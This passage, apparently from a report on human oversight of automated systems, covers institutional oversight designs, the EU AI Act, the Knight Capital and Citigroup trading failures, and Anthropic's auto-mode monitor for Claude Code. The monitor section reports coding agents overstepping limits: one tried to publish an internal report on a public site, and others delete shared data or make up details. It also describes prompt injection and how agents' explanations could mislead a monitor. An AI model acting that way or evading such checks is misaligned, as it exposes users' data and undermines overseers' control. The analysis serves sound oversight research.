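Green partly anticipates this. He wants the report to include a plan for monitoring human oversight after adoption, for example by tracking officials' overrides to check for racial disparities. But the plan mainly covers how people use the algorithm, and he does not specify which findings should make the agency withdraw the algorithm or who could order that. In the Bavarian tax case, for example, auditors found failures during use but had no power to stop the system. A council could close this gap by approving one version for one year and setting an error rate above which the approval lapses. It would then need to keep measuring errors,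 for example through a sampling audit.

### Designing institutions around distrust

Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, one of the two critics of the Act's rule on automation bias, takes a position between Article 14's and Green's. He would keep human overseers but design their institutions on the assumption that some will be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from democratic theory, which holds that citizens can trust a democracy partly because elections, courts and separate branches of government limit officials who may not deserve trust.

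Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is made, such as a doctor who consults an AI diagnosis, from those who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal boards. Both may lack skill or have the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles:

- Justification: organisations show that overseers can do their job, preferably through tests.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on pleasing a client.
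- Collective decisions: several people decide, so that one person's bad motives matter less.
- Limited powers: separate bodies check one another.
- Accountability: people affected by a decision can appeal or go to court.
- Transparency: organisations publish how their oversight works and how well it performs.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years is harder to capture, but takes three years of knowledge about the system with them. Collective decisions can also amplify errors if members defer to one another.

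Laux suggests that the two-person rule for biometric matches needs a third person if it is meant to make decisions more competent. With the same 16% error rates, and independent errors, a majority of three would wrongly confirm about 7% of false matches and wrongly reject about 7% of true ones, both lower than for one reviewer. But two reviewers who must agree would confirm only 2.6% of false matches, so the Act's version is better if the main purpose is to prevent wrongful arrests.

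He largely accepts Green's demand for evidence but points out that researchers cannot test whether oversight makes decisions fairer until people agree on what fairness means in that setting. They can test whether it reduces deaths and injuries, because nearly everyone agrees that these are bad. This distinction is a useful correction to Green, although an agency can still measure plain errors while the argument about fairness continues.

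Laux's proposal is still untested, and he expects it to help more reliably with bad incentives than with lack of skill. Rotation, appeals and publicity give overseers reasons to try harder, but they don't help a person follow an AI agent that acts in milliseconds.

### Three layers for a brain scan

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to cover individual and institutional oversight in one framework. The group, which includes Laux, drew on psychology, computer science, law and other fields at a 2025 seminar in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity that may be spread over several people and organisations, and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. At every level, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

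One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in the brain on head scans. It flags suspicious scans, moves them up the radiologist's list and highlights the area of concern. Three layers of people oversee it:

| Layer | Who oversees | What they examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | Each scan and the software's output | Override the output, ask for a second opinion, alert the emergency team |
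| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Alerts, overrides and incidents over weeks or months | Retrain the model or staff, limit the software to some patients, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audits, reports of harm and legal claims | Require changes, restrict or withdraw approval |

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the software starts to miss small bleeds on its images. A radiologist notices a missed bleed and corrects the report, and a colleague does the same the next day. Each thinks it is an isolated mistake. At the monthly review, a senior radiologist sees that overrides have doubled since the scanner arrived. The hospital suspends the software for that machine and tells the vendor, and a regulator can then ask whether other hospitals have the same problem.

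The real-time layer is still important here because only it can help the patient whose scan is on the screen. But correcting the report cannot undo a delay the software has already caused. If the software misses a bleed, the scan stays low on the list, and the radiologist may find the bleed an hour later than they would have without the software.

The layers also depend on one another more than the table shows. If the software misses ten bleeds a month and radiologists catch eight of them, the hospital records eight overrides. Suppose the software misses 30 after the new scanner arrives, and radiologists who have come to trust the software catch only ten. Recorded overrides then rise from eight to ten, which looks harmless, but the number of bleeds that nobody catches rises from two to 20. The systemic layer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on the real-time layer, for example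 from a senior radiologist who rereads randomly chosen scans without seeing the earlier results. Gaube and colleagues include audits by a senior radiologist, but whether those audits would reveal this problem depends on how the hospital selects the scans.

The group turned the framework into a template and filled it in for head scans, hiring, air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. This showed that the template can describe quite different kinds of work. The group did not measure whether an organisation that uses the template has fewer accidents, which is the standard in their own definition.

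When several AI agents interact, their combined behaviour can be hard to interpret, and Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight, their paper's main focus, may be infeasible. They suggest that such systems may also need guardrails that developers put in place before deployment. For a group of fast AI agents, a limit built into the software would then be the equivalent of the radiologist, and people would work mainly in the other two layers.

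### When everyone could stop the system and nobody must

Adding layers can also diffuse responsibility. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they applied the template to hiring and documented the roles, which included two formally designated overseers. In their example, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The researchers did not observe diffused responsibility in a real company, but they also list unclear or diffused responsibility as a risk in air traffic control and head scans.

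In the hiring template, divided oversight could leave a problem uncorrected. A hiring manager looks at individual applicants, a technician watches averages, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems are unfair. The technician and the compliance officer can both stop the scoring software, but the template tells all three people to intervene according to their training, duties and discretion, and sets no threshold at which anyone must. The technician might see more errors for one group and send a warning while the compliance officer waits for a formal complaint, and the software would keep scoring applicants even though both had used their discretion.

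This differs from social loafing, because everyone may work hard and still believe that the decision belongs to someone else. It also differs from Green's worry that managers will push the blame onto one junior employee, though the two problems can occur in the same case. Nobody feels obliged to act before the harm, and afterwards the organisation blames the hiring manager, whose name is on the rejection letter.

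The AI Act deals with part of this by placing duties on organisations. A deployer that has reason to suspect a risk must suspend the system, and it is no excuse that the technician and the compliance officer each expected the other to do it. Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to divide the work among them. To avoid the gap, a company should therefore write down who must suspend the software, on what evidence and within what time, and name a deputy. For instance, the technician might have to switch off scoring within an hour, without asking anyone, if the transcription error rate for any group exceeds 10%.

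A similar gap can arise between companies. Poor results may go unreported because the provider expects deployers to report them, while the deployers assume the provider has already noticed. The provider has few details about each of its many customers, and each deployer knows only about its own applicants. They would do better to agree in the contract on what data the deployer sends, how often, and who warns the other companies.

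### Whether system-level oversight could satisfy Article 14

A deployer might replace per-decision review entirely with automatic limits, logs, random audits and a small team that monitors the system as a whole. Article 14 of the EU AI Act governs how the provider designs the system, and the deployer's own duties are in Article 26. But the deployer can use this arrangement lawfully only if it counts as human oversight under the Act.

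The wording of Article 14 gives system-level oversight a good deal of support. The article requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, which need not mean checking every output. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the provider may build them into the system. Monitoring for anomalies can use aggregate data, as it did with the bank's refusals. The special rule on biometric matches may be the best argument. If Article 14 already required someone to approve every output, lawmakers would have had little reason to write a separate rule requiring it for one kind of system.

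Other phrases in the Act suggest an overseer who can deal with individual cases. Overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly, override or reverse it "in any particular situation", and intervene while the system is running. According to Recital 73, the system should, where appropriate, help them decide whether, when and how to intervene to avoid negative consequences. These requirements suit a radiologist much better than a committee that reads quarterly figures. Because the Act assigns oversight to natural persons, an automatic monitor can assist but not replace them.

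The bank could probably comply without reviewing each decision if the decisions are reversible. It would need trained people on duty who watch the pattern of refusals, can look up and reverse any single refusal, and can stop the system safely. Reversibility matters because the Act lists reversing an output alongside overriding it, and people can reverse many decisions after they take effect. Approving the system before use and then auditing it annually would probably not be enough, since nobody would be overseeing it in between.

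The answer is much less clear for an AI agent that takes irreversible actions in milliseconds, too fast for anyone to override. The provider could make the agent wait for approval before those actions and let it do everything else at full speed. Or the provider could argue that a built-in limit is the "appropriate and proportionate" measure for such an agent. That argument is plausible for small payments, where a limit caps the loss, but weak for deleting medical records.

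A bank that satisfied the AI Act would still have to consider data protection law. With some exceptions, the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the bank removed the loan officer from each decision, its refusals could fall under that rule. Where an exception allows such decisions, applicants can generally still ask for a person to intervene, so the bank would need staff to handle these requests. Green's criticism would apply here, since many applicants will not know that they can ask and those who do may wait a long time.

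Much will also depend on how authorities test compliance. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to draft standards that include procedures for human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist would favour oversight by an individual reviewer, because an inspector can easily confirm that there is a reviewer, a training certificate and a stop button. In a trial, the inspector might plant 100 wrong loan refusals and count how many the bank corrects within a week. This would expose a reviewer who approves every decision the system makes, which a checklist would miss.

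## Knight Capital and automatic limits in electronic trading

Nobody has time to override an AI agent that acts in milliseconds. Stock markets have had this problem for years, because trading software can complete an order before anyone has read it. Regulators therefore require firms to build limits into the software beforehand. The American broker Knight Capital was already subject to such a rule on 1 August 2012, when a botched software update set off about 45 minutes of unwanted trading that cost it more than $460 million.

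### One server out of eight

The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges. For example, a parent order for 1,000 shares might become ten child orders for 100 shares each. The software has to count the shares it has traded so that it stops after the tenth child order.

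An old function called Power Peg used to count the shares bought or sold and stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending child orders without end if anything activated it.

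In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this. Installing the code in stages didn't reveal the mistake, probably because customers sent no orders with the flag until the programme began.

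When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them, and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

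That is an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight would have made about 178,000 more trades while a reviewer spent two minutes checking the first.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. According to the SEC (2013), this was its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Warnings that prompted no action

At 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight began sending automatic emails to a group of staff. The 97 emails named SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff had time to investigate, so speed does not explain why they missed these first warnings. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. To recognize the problem, a reader would also have had to know that nobody should have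 been using the Power Peg function.

Senior people did see the next warning. When the market opened, they saw a large position building up in an account where Knight temporarily put trades it could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen sent no alerts and did not display limits, so viewers had to know them already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the problem but did not yet comprehend it. Under the theory of distributed situation awareness, the emails, the record of completed orders and the screen would count as knowledge held by the system, but no one at Knight put them together in time.

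Knight also had no procedure for serious incidents, so its technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt, the team undid the latest change, often a sensible way to fix software, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. These servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so more servers began running it, as the eighth already was.

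Knight could have disconnected SMARS without first diagnosing the malfunction. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

### Checks before each order

The American rule, known as Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it by July 2011. It requires controls at several points:

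1. Before an order goes out, software must block it if it would take the customer or the whole firm over a pre-set credit or capital limit.
2. Software must also block orders that have an implausible price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.
3. The firm must keep a written description of its controls and review how well they work at least once a year.
4. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

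A capital limit could have stopped Knight's trading early. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion. At that pace, if Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to its order system, the limit would have blocked further orders within about a second. A limit for the whole firm would have to be much higher to allow normal business, but even a $100 million limit would have taken effect after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

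A more precise control would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. In the 1,000-share example, it would have blocked the eleventh child order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, tells firms to make this comparison to catch software stuck in a loop.

Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but too few on the orders SMARS sent out. Staff missed this gap in the initial assessment under the rule because they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, either then or in later periodic reviews. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. This could have prompted the question, but Knight fixed that system without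 considering whether others could also send erroneous orders.

The chief executive's certificate did not help either. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, as it should have. The SEC treated this as a violation, although the chief executive had not noticed the wording. Correct wording would have changed little, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all believed that Knight complied and would probably have signed a false certificate in good faith.

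### A stop function and alerts within five seconds

The European rules are more detailed. The table compares the main controls in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) with what went wrong at Knight.

| Control | What the firm must do | Part of the Knight failure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test new or substantially changed algorithms away from the live system | Power Peg, untested after the 2005 change |
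| Review of changes | Have a designated person review each material change beforehand | The faulty installation, though perhaps not the missed server |
| Limits before each order | Block orders that exceed limits on price, value, volume or number of messages, or that threaten the firm's own risk limits | The flood of child orders and the growing position |
| Repetition limit | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated person restarts it | The endless loop |
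| Real-time alerts | Alert staff within five seconds of unexpected trading | The monitoring screen without alerts |
| Stop function | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | The 45 minutes of trading |
| Yearly self-assessment | Validate systems and controls, and test them at twice the busiest recent volume | The reviews that overlooked SMARS, and the screen that fell behind |

Some of these controls would have helped less than the table suggests. A reviewer could have approved good code, and the technician would still have failed to copy it to the eighth server. The second check the SEC suggested, on the installation itself, is better for this kind of mistake.

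The alerts would have been useful but slow compared with the software. At its average pace, Knight made about 7,400 trades in five seconds. If staff had then taken three minutes to respond, the unwanted position would have reached about $450 million. Alerts therefore work best as a backup to a limit that has already blocked the orders.

The stop function cancels orders that have not yet traded. At Knight, staff would also have had to shut down SMARS, or it would have sent new orders to replace the cancelled ones. The European regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. But neither step reverses completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell or buy back whatever it had already traded.

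### A $444 billion typing error

The United Kingdom kept the European regulation after leaving the EU, and a mistake at Citigroup's London broker later tested this kind of control. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for a dollar amount and another for a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's two main financial regulators, describe what happened next.

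The trader did check the total. But a price feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which seemed right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which the trader could not override. Most reported soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of these with one click. A final box gave the value of the remaining order as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

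| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before reaching the trading system | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. Citigroup was also lucky that the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the whole day. Still, the firm sold 24 times as much as it intended and lost $48 million. A European share index fell by about 4% within five minutes of the sale starting.

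The people assigned to monitor trading did much worse than the software. The usual monitoring team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trade. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

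The trader discovered the mistake while checking whether a junior colleague had booked a different entry correctly. The risk screen showed a rapidly growing exposure in the wrong direction. The trader found the cause and cancelled the order within about three and a half minutes.

The regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. They found that a hard block on the value of the whole order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the firm had not extended it to London. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, so this was another case in which an organisation received warnings but did not fix the problem in time.

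The missing block gives only limited protection. It was set at $4 billion in New York, and Citigroup chose the same figure for London after the incident, so a trader who meant to sell $58 million could still enter an order for $3 billion without triggering it. Other limits might catch that order, but a size limit can only flag an order as unusually large, and a big trading firm has to allow some very large orders.

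### What people still have to do

Automatic limits leave people with at least three jobs, which require different amounts of awareness.

Whoever sets the limits needs to know what normal trading looks like and how much the firm can afford to lose, but can take days to decide. The main danger is that nobody reviews the limits afterwards. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup changed its limit so that an order would be suspended after a price movement of 15% instead of 5%. It did not review the change until after the 2022 incident, when it restored the 5% limit. ESMA wants traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set limits together and to record how often each one is triggered. These records would help a firm notice a limit that is never reached, or one so tight that traders have got used to asking for exceptions.

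Responsibility for the limits can also be unclear. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten trading firms it covered had adequate pre-trade controls. But some had not properly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. At some firms, a few people had to handle a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

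Investigating an alert takes much more awareness of the current situation, because the investigator has to work out, often within minutes, which system is responsible, whether the trading is intended, and what will happen if it continues. Better alerts can make this easier. Citigroup's monitoring desk received 284 messages about individual orders, but it might well have reacted to a single message that one trader was selling $189 billion of shares. ESMA also recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order details. That would have given the trader another chance to notice the wrong field.

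The decision to stop has to be the fastest, but it can require the least knowledge. Knight's staff could have made it knowing only that a position was far above its limit, that nobody could explain it, and that disconnecting SMARS was safe. Even this takes time, and Knight's position grew by an average of $66 million every 27 seconds, which is how long distracted people in automated cars often needed before taking control. A firm can speed up the decision by setting a rule in advance, for instance that staff disconnect first and investigate afterwards whenever an unexplained position exceeds $50 million. This would cause some false alarms, but stopping trading unnecessarily for ten minutes would only lose a broker some business and annoy some customers, and would cost far less than Knight lost.

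### AI in trading

Knight's router and Citigroup's order system followed fixed rules. ESMA reports that some firms now use more advanced AI, including generative AI, to decide what to trade, and that conventional software then places the orders, often without anyone intervening. ESMA expects firms to consider this use of AI when they set limits, and to watch for small adjustments to a model that add up to a major untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify trading as a high-risk use, so its rules on human oversight do not apply, and oversight depends mostly on the trading rules.

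A limit on a firm's position works the same way whether a simple formula or a neural network chose the trade. It is less useful against problems that involve many firms. Suppose 100 firms each let their AI agents sell up to $50 million of a stock, and all the agents react to the same news. They could sell $5 billion within moments without any firm exceeding its limit. Such herding is one of the Bank of England's main concerns. In April 2026, the Bank was working with other countries to study it among AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

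In June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that existing frameworks were not built for autonomous agents. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that she also doubted whether firms could rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does, and suggested that they might need "kill switches" to halt AI activity. She did not propose specific rules (The Next Web, 2026). Giving each firm a switch would not ensure that it is used in time, since a firm whose own trading looks normal has little reason to press it.

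Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* quotes the Bank's financial policy committee, which suggests that AI models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely. A position limit would restrict how much such a model could trade, but it would not detect the purpose of its trades.

### Harms that are hard to count

Financial risk is unusually easy to limit because a firm can decide beforehand how much it is willing to lose, add up its exposure across thousands of trades, and compare the total with a fixed number in a fraction of a second. Some risks from AI agents can be limited in the same way. A company could stop an agent from spending more than $500 a day, sending more than 50 emails an hour or deleting more than 100 files without approval. Such limits take little effort to add, and they would catch an agent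 stuck in a loop like Knight's.

For many other harms, the damage depends little on the number of actions. An agent may attach the company's entire customer database to a single email, or delete one file that is the only copy of a contract. Limits of zero would prevent both, but would also stop the agent from sending useful emails or clearing out old files. Telling harmful actions from useful ones requires a person or an automatic monitor that can judge what an action means. Other harms, such as unfair hiring decisions, may take months to show up in any figure that a limit could be based on.

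Limits on money are also harder to evade. ESMA warns that traders might get round a hard block by splitting a large order into small ones, and a firm can prevent this by limiting the total. A limit on total payments would also stop an AI agent from evading a cap by splitting one large payment into 20 small ones. But if the agent spread a confidential document over 20 ordinary-looking emails, the company would have no obvious total to check.

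## Coding agents and the move from human approval to automatic checks

Unlike a trading limit, an automatic monitor for an AI agent has to judge what each action means. The AI company Anthropic uses one in Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Claude Code used to ask users to approve most consequential steps. Since August 2026, an AI model has done most of this checking by default, and Anthropic has published figures comparing the model's checks with human approval.

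### Asking permission one command at a time

A programmer might ask Claude Code to find out why a website's login page has stopped working. The agent first reads the relevant files, which needs no approval. It then proposes a command (a text instruction to the computer), such as one that runs the website's tests. Claude Code displays the command and waits for the programmer to approve or reject it. If the programmer approves, the command runs, and the agent receives the result and proposes another step. In this "Manual mode", Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

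This is per-decision review, which makes the agent wait so that the user can keep up. Its weakness is approval fatigue, since a user may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day while doing other work. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

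Many users avoid the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules were very broad. Some approved any code run through Python, a programming language that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who has approved the same kind of command 20 times may want the agent to stop asking, or may no longer be reading the requests.

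### Rules, a fast filter and a slower second check

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to replace most of these requests. From 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. By December, it was the default on every plan for people using a recent version in a terminal or VS Code.

In the March design, an action goes through up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files. They also allow narrow kinds of command that the user has approved in advance, but auto mode ignores very broad approvals like the Python one.
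2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can review and undo these edits with software that records every version.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, an AI model that answers only yes or no. Anthropic told it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the same model examines it again and reasons step by step before it gives a final answer.

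The monitor blocks actions based on more than twenty rules, a short list of exceptions, and what the user asked for. The rules cover actions such as deleting data irreversibly, sending internal data outside the organisation, weakening security and skipping required reviews. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the monitor blocked the attempt.

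That agent was trying to finish its task, and Anthropic tuned the monitor mainly to catch this kind of overeagerness, along with honest mistakes. If a user says "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), an agent might delete branches on a server that colleagues share. The monitor should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user's vague request may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

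When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops the agent if there is no user to ask.

### What the monitor sees

The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the monitor to allow something dangerous. For instance, an agent about to delete a folder might write that the user has already agreed, or that it created the folder itself. Either claim could be false even if the agent didn't mean to deceive anyone.

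Anthropic also removes the results of earlier actions, such as the text of a web page the agent has opened, from the monitor's input. An attacker can plant instructions in a page or file to take control of an agent, a technique known as prompt injection. Removing the results prevents the monitor from following instructions planted in them. A separate check scans this material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

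In Anthropic's tests, the monitor did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The chosen arrangement still leaves the monitor without some useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. Anthropic has since given the monitor more facts, including whether an upload's destination is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. Claude Code collects these facts itself, so the monitor does not have to rely on the agent's account.

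### The first error rates

Anthropic published these results in March:

| | False alarm rate, 10,000 ordinary actions | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would stop about 19 of them but also block about 850 harmless actions. With the second check, the monitor would stop about 17 dangerous actions and block only 40 harmless ones. At that false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks through false alarms alone, so Claude Code should rarely call the user back unnecessarily.

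The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

Anthropic accepted that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, but its next study suggested that few people review actions that carefully.

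### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command did not run even if they did. This is much like the planted-error test that Reid and colleagues recommend. Anthropic then ran the monitor on the same commands.

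| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the monitor blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 of the dangerous ones, or 89.6%, only six more than the 937 the monitor blocked by itself.

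If the testers' misses had been independent of the monitor's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor missed. They caught six, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked. Six is a small number, but even the top of the 95% range, about 11%, is below 15%. People apparently had more trouble catching the commands that the monitor missed. A person who reads the same line of text as the monitor is therefore a poor backup, and would probably help more by checking information that the monitor doesn't receive.

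The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may be because people who approve without reading get through requests faster, and so are more likely to reach 50. Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. At the early rate throughout, the testers would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

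In signal detection theory, such a low rate could mean that the testers could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or that they were very reluctant to reject anything. Anthropic did not report how often they rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users reject requests in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, compared with 2 for the balanced reviewer in the earlier example. With the same d′ but more suspicion, they could have caught 78% of the dangerous commands, but they would also have rejected half of the harmless ones. Nobody could work like that for long, so users would need to get better at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, not just be more careful.

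### Why people reject plans

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a task, compared with 3% of its requests for a single action.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) helps explain the difference through interviews with 17 experienced developers. They rarely watched agents work but put considerable effort into planning, partly because a design is easier to change than finished code. A plan is also written in terms of what the user wants to achieve. To judge a single command, the user has to work out its side effects, often without knowing why the agent needs it. Most of the developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so other programmers may have different habits.

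The 39% suggests that people read plans, which makes plans a better place to ask for human judgement. It does not measure the share of dangerous plans that people catch, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design.

Approving a plan is not enough, because the agent may depart from it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers tended to treat the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants who wrote rules in advance blocked fewer actions that exceeded the agent's authority than participants who reviewed each action themselves or left the review to an AI model. People also did poorly at checking individual actions, and had explicitly approved most of those that exceeded the agent's authority. A sensible division would be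 for people to judge the plan and a monitor to check the individual actions.

### How auto mode does on other tests

The August study has important limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistaken approval had no consequences for their work. Real users might take more care with their own database, or less because nobody is evaluating them. The commands were also meant to be clearly dangerous, while in real use, whether a command is a mistake often depends on what the user intended.

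Anthropic's evidence from real use also supports auto mode, but it is weaker than it looks. An AI model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The scale ran from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

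However, users choose which mode to use, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so mistakes in manual approval sessions may have been able to do more damage. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual approval sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

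A prompt injection test by the company Trajectory Labs shows even less about the monitor. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the monitor had almost nothing to stop because the models resisted nearly all attacks on their own. With all permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

The software developer Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the August results. An independent test had already given a much less flattering picture in April. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could change. The miss rate varied widely with the choice of test:

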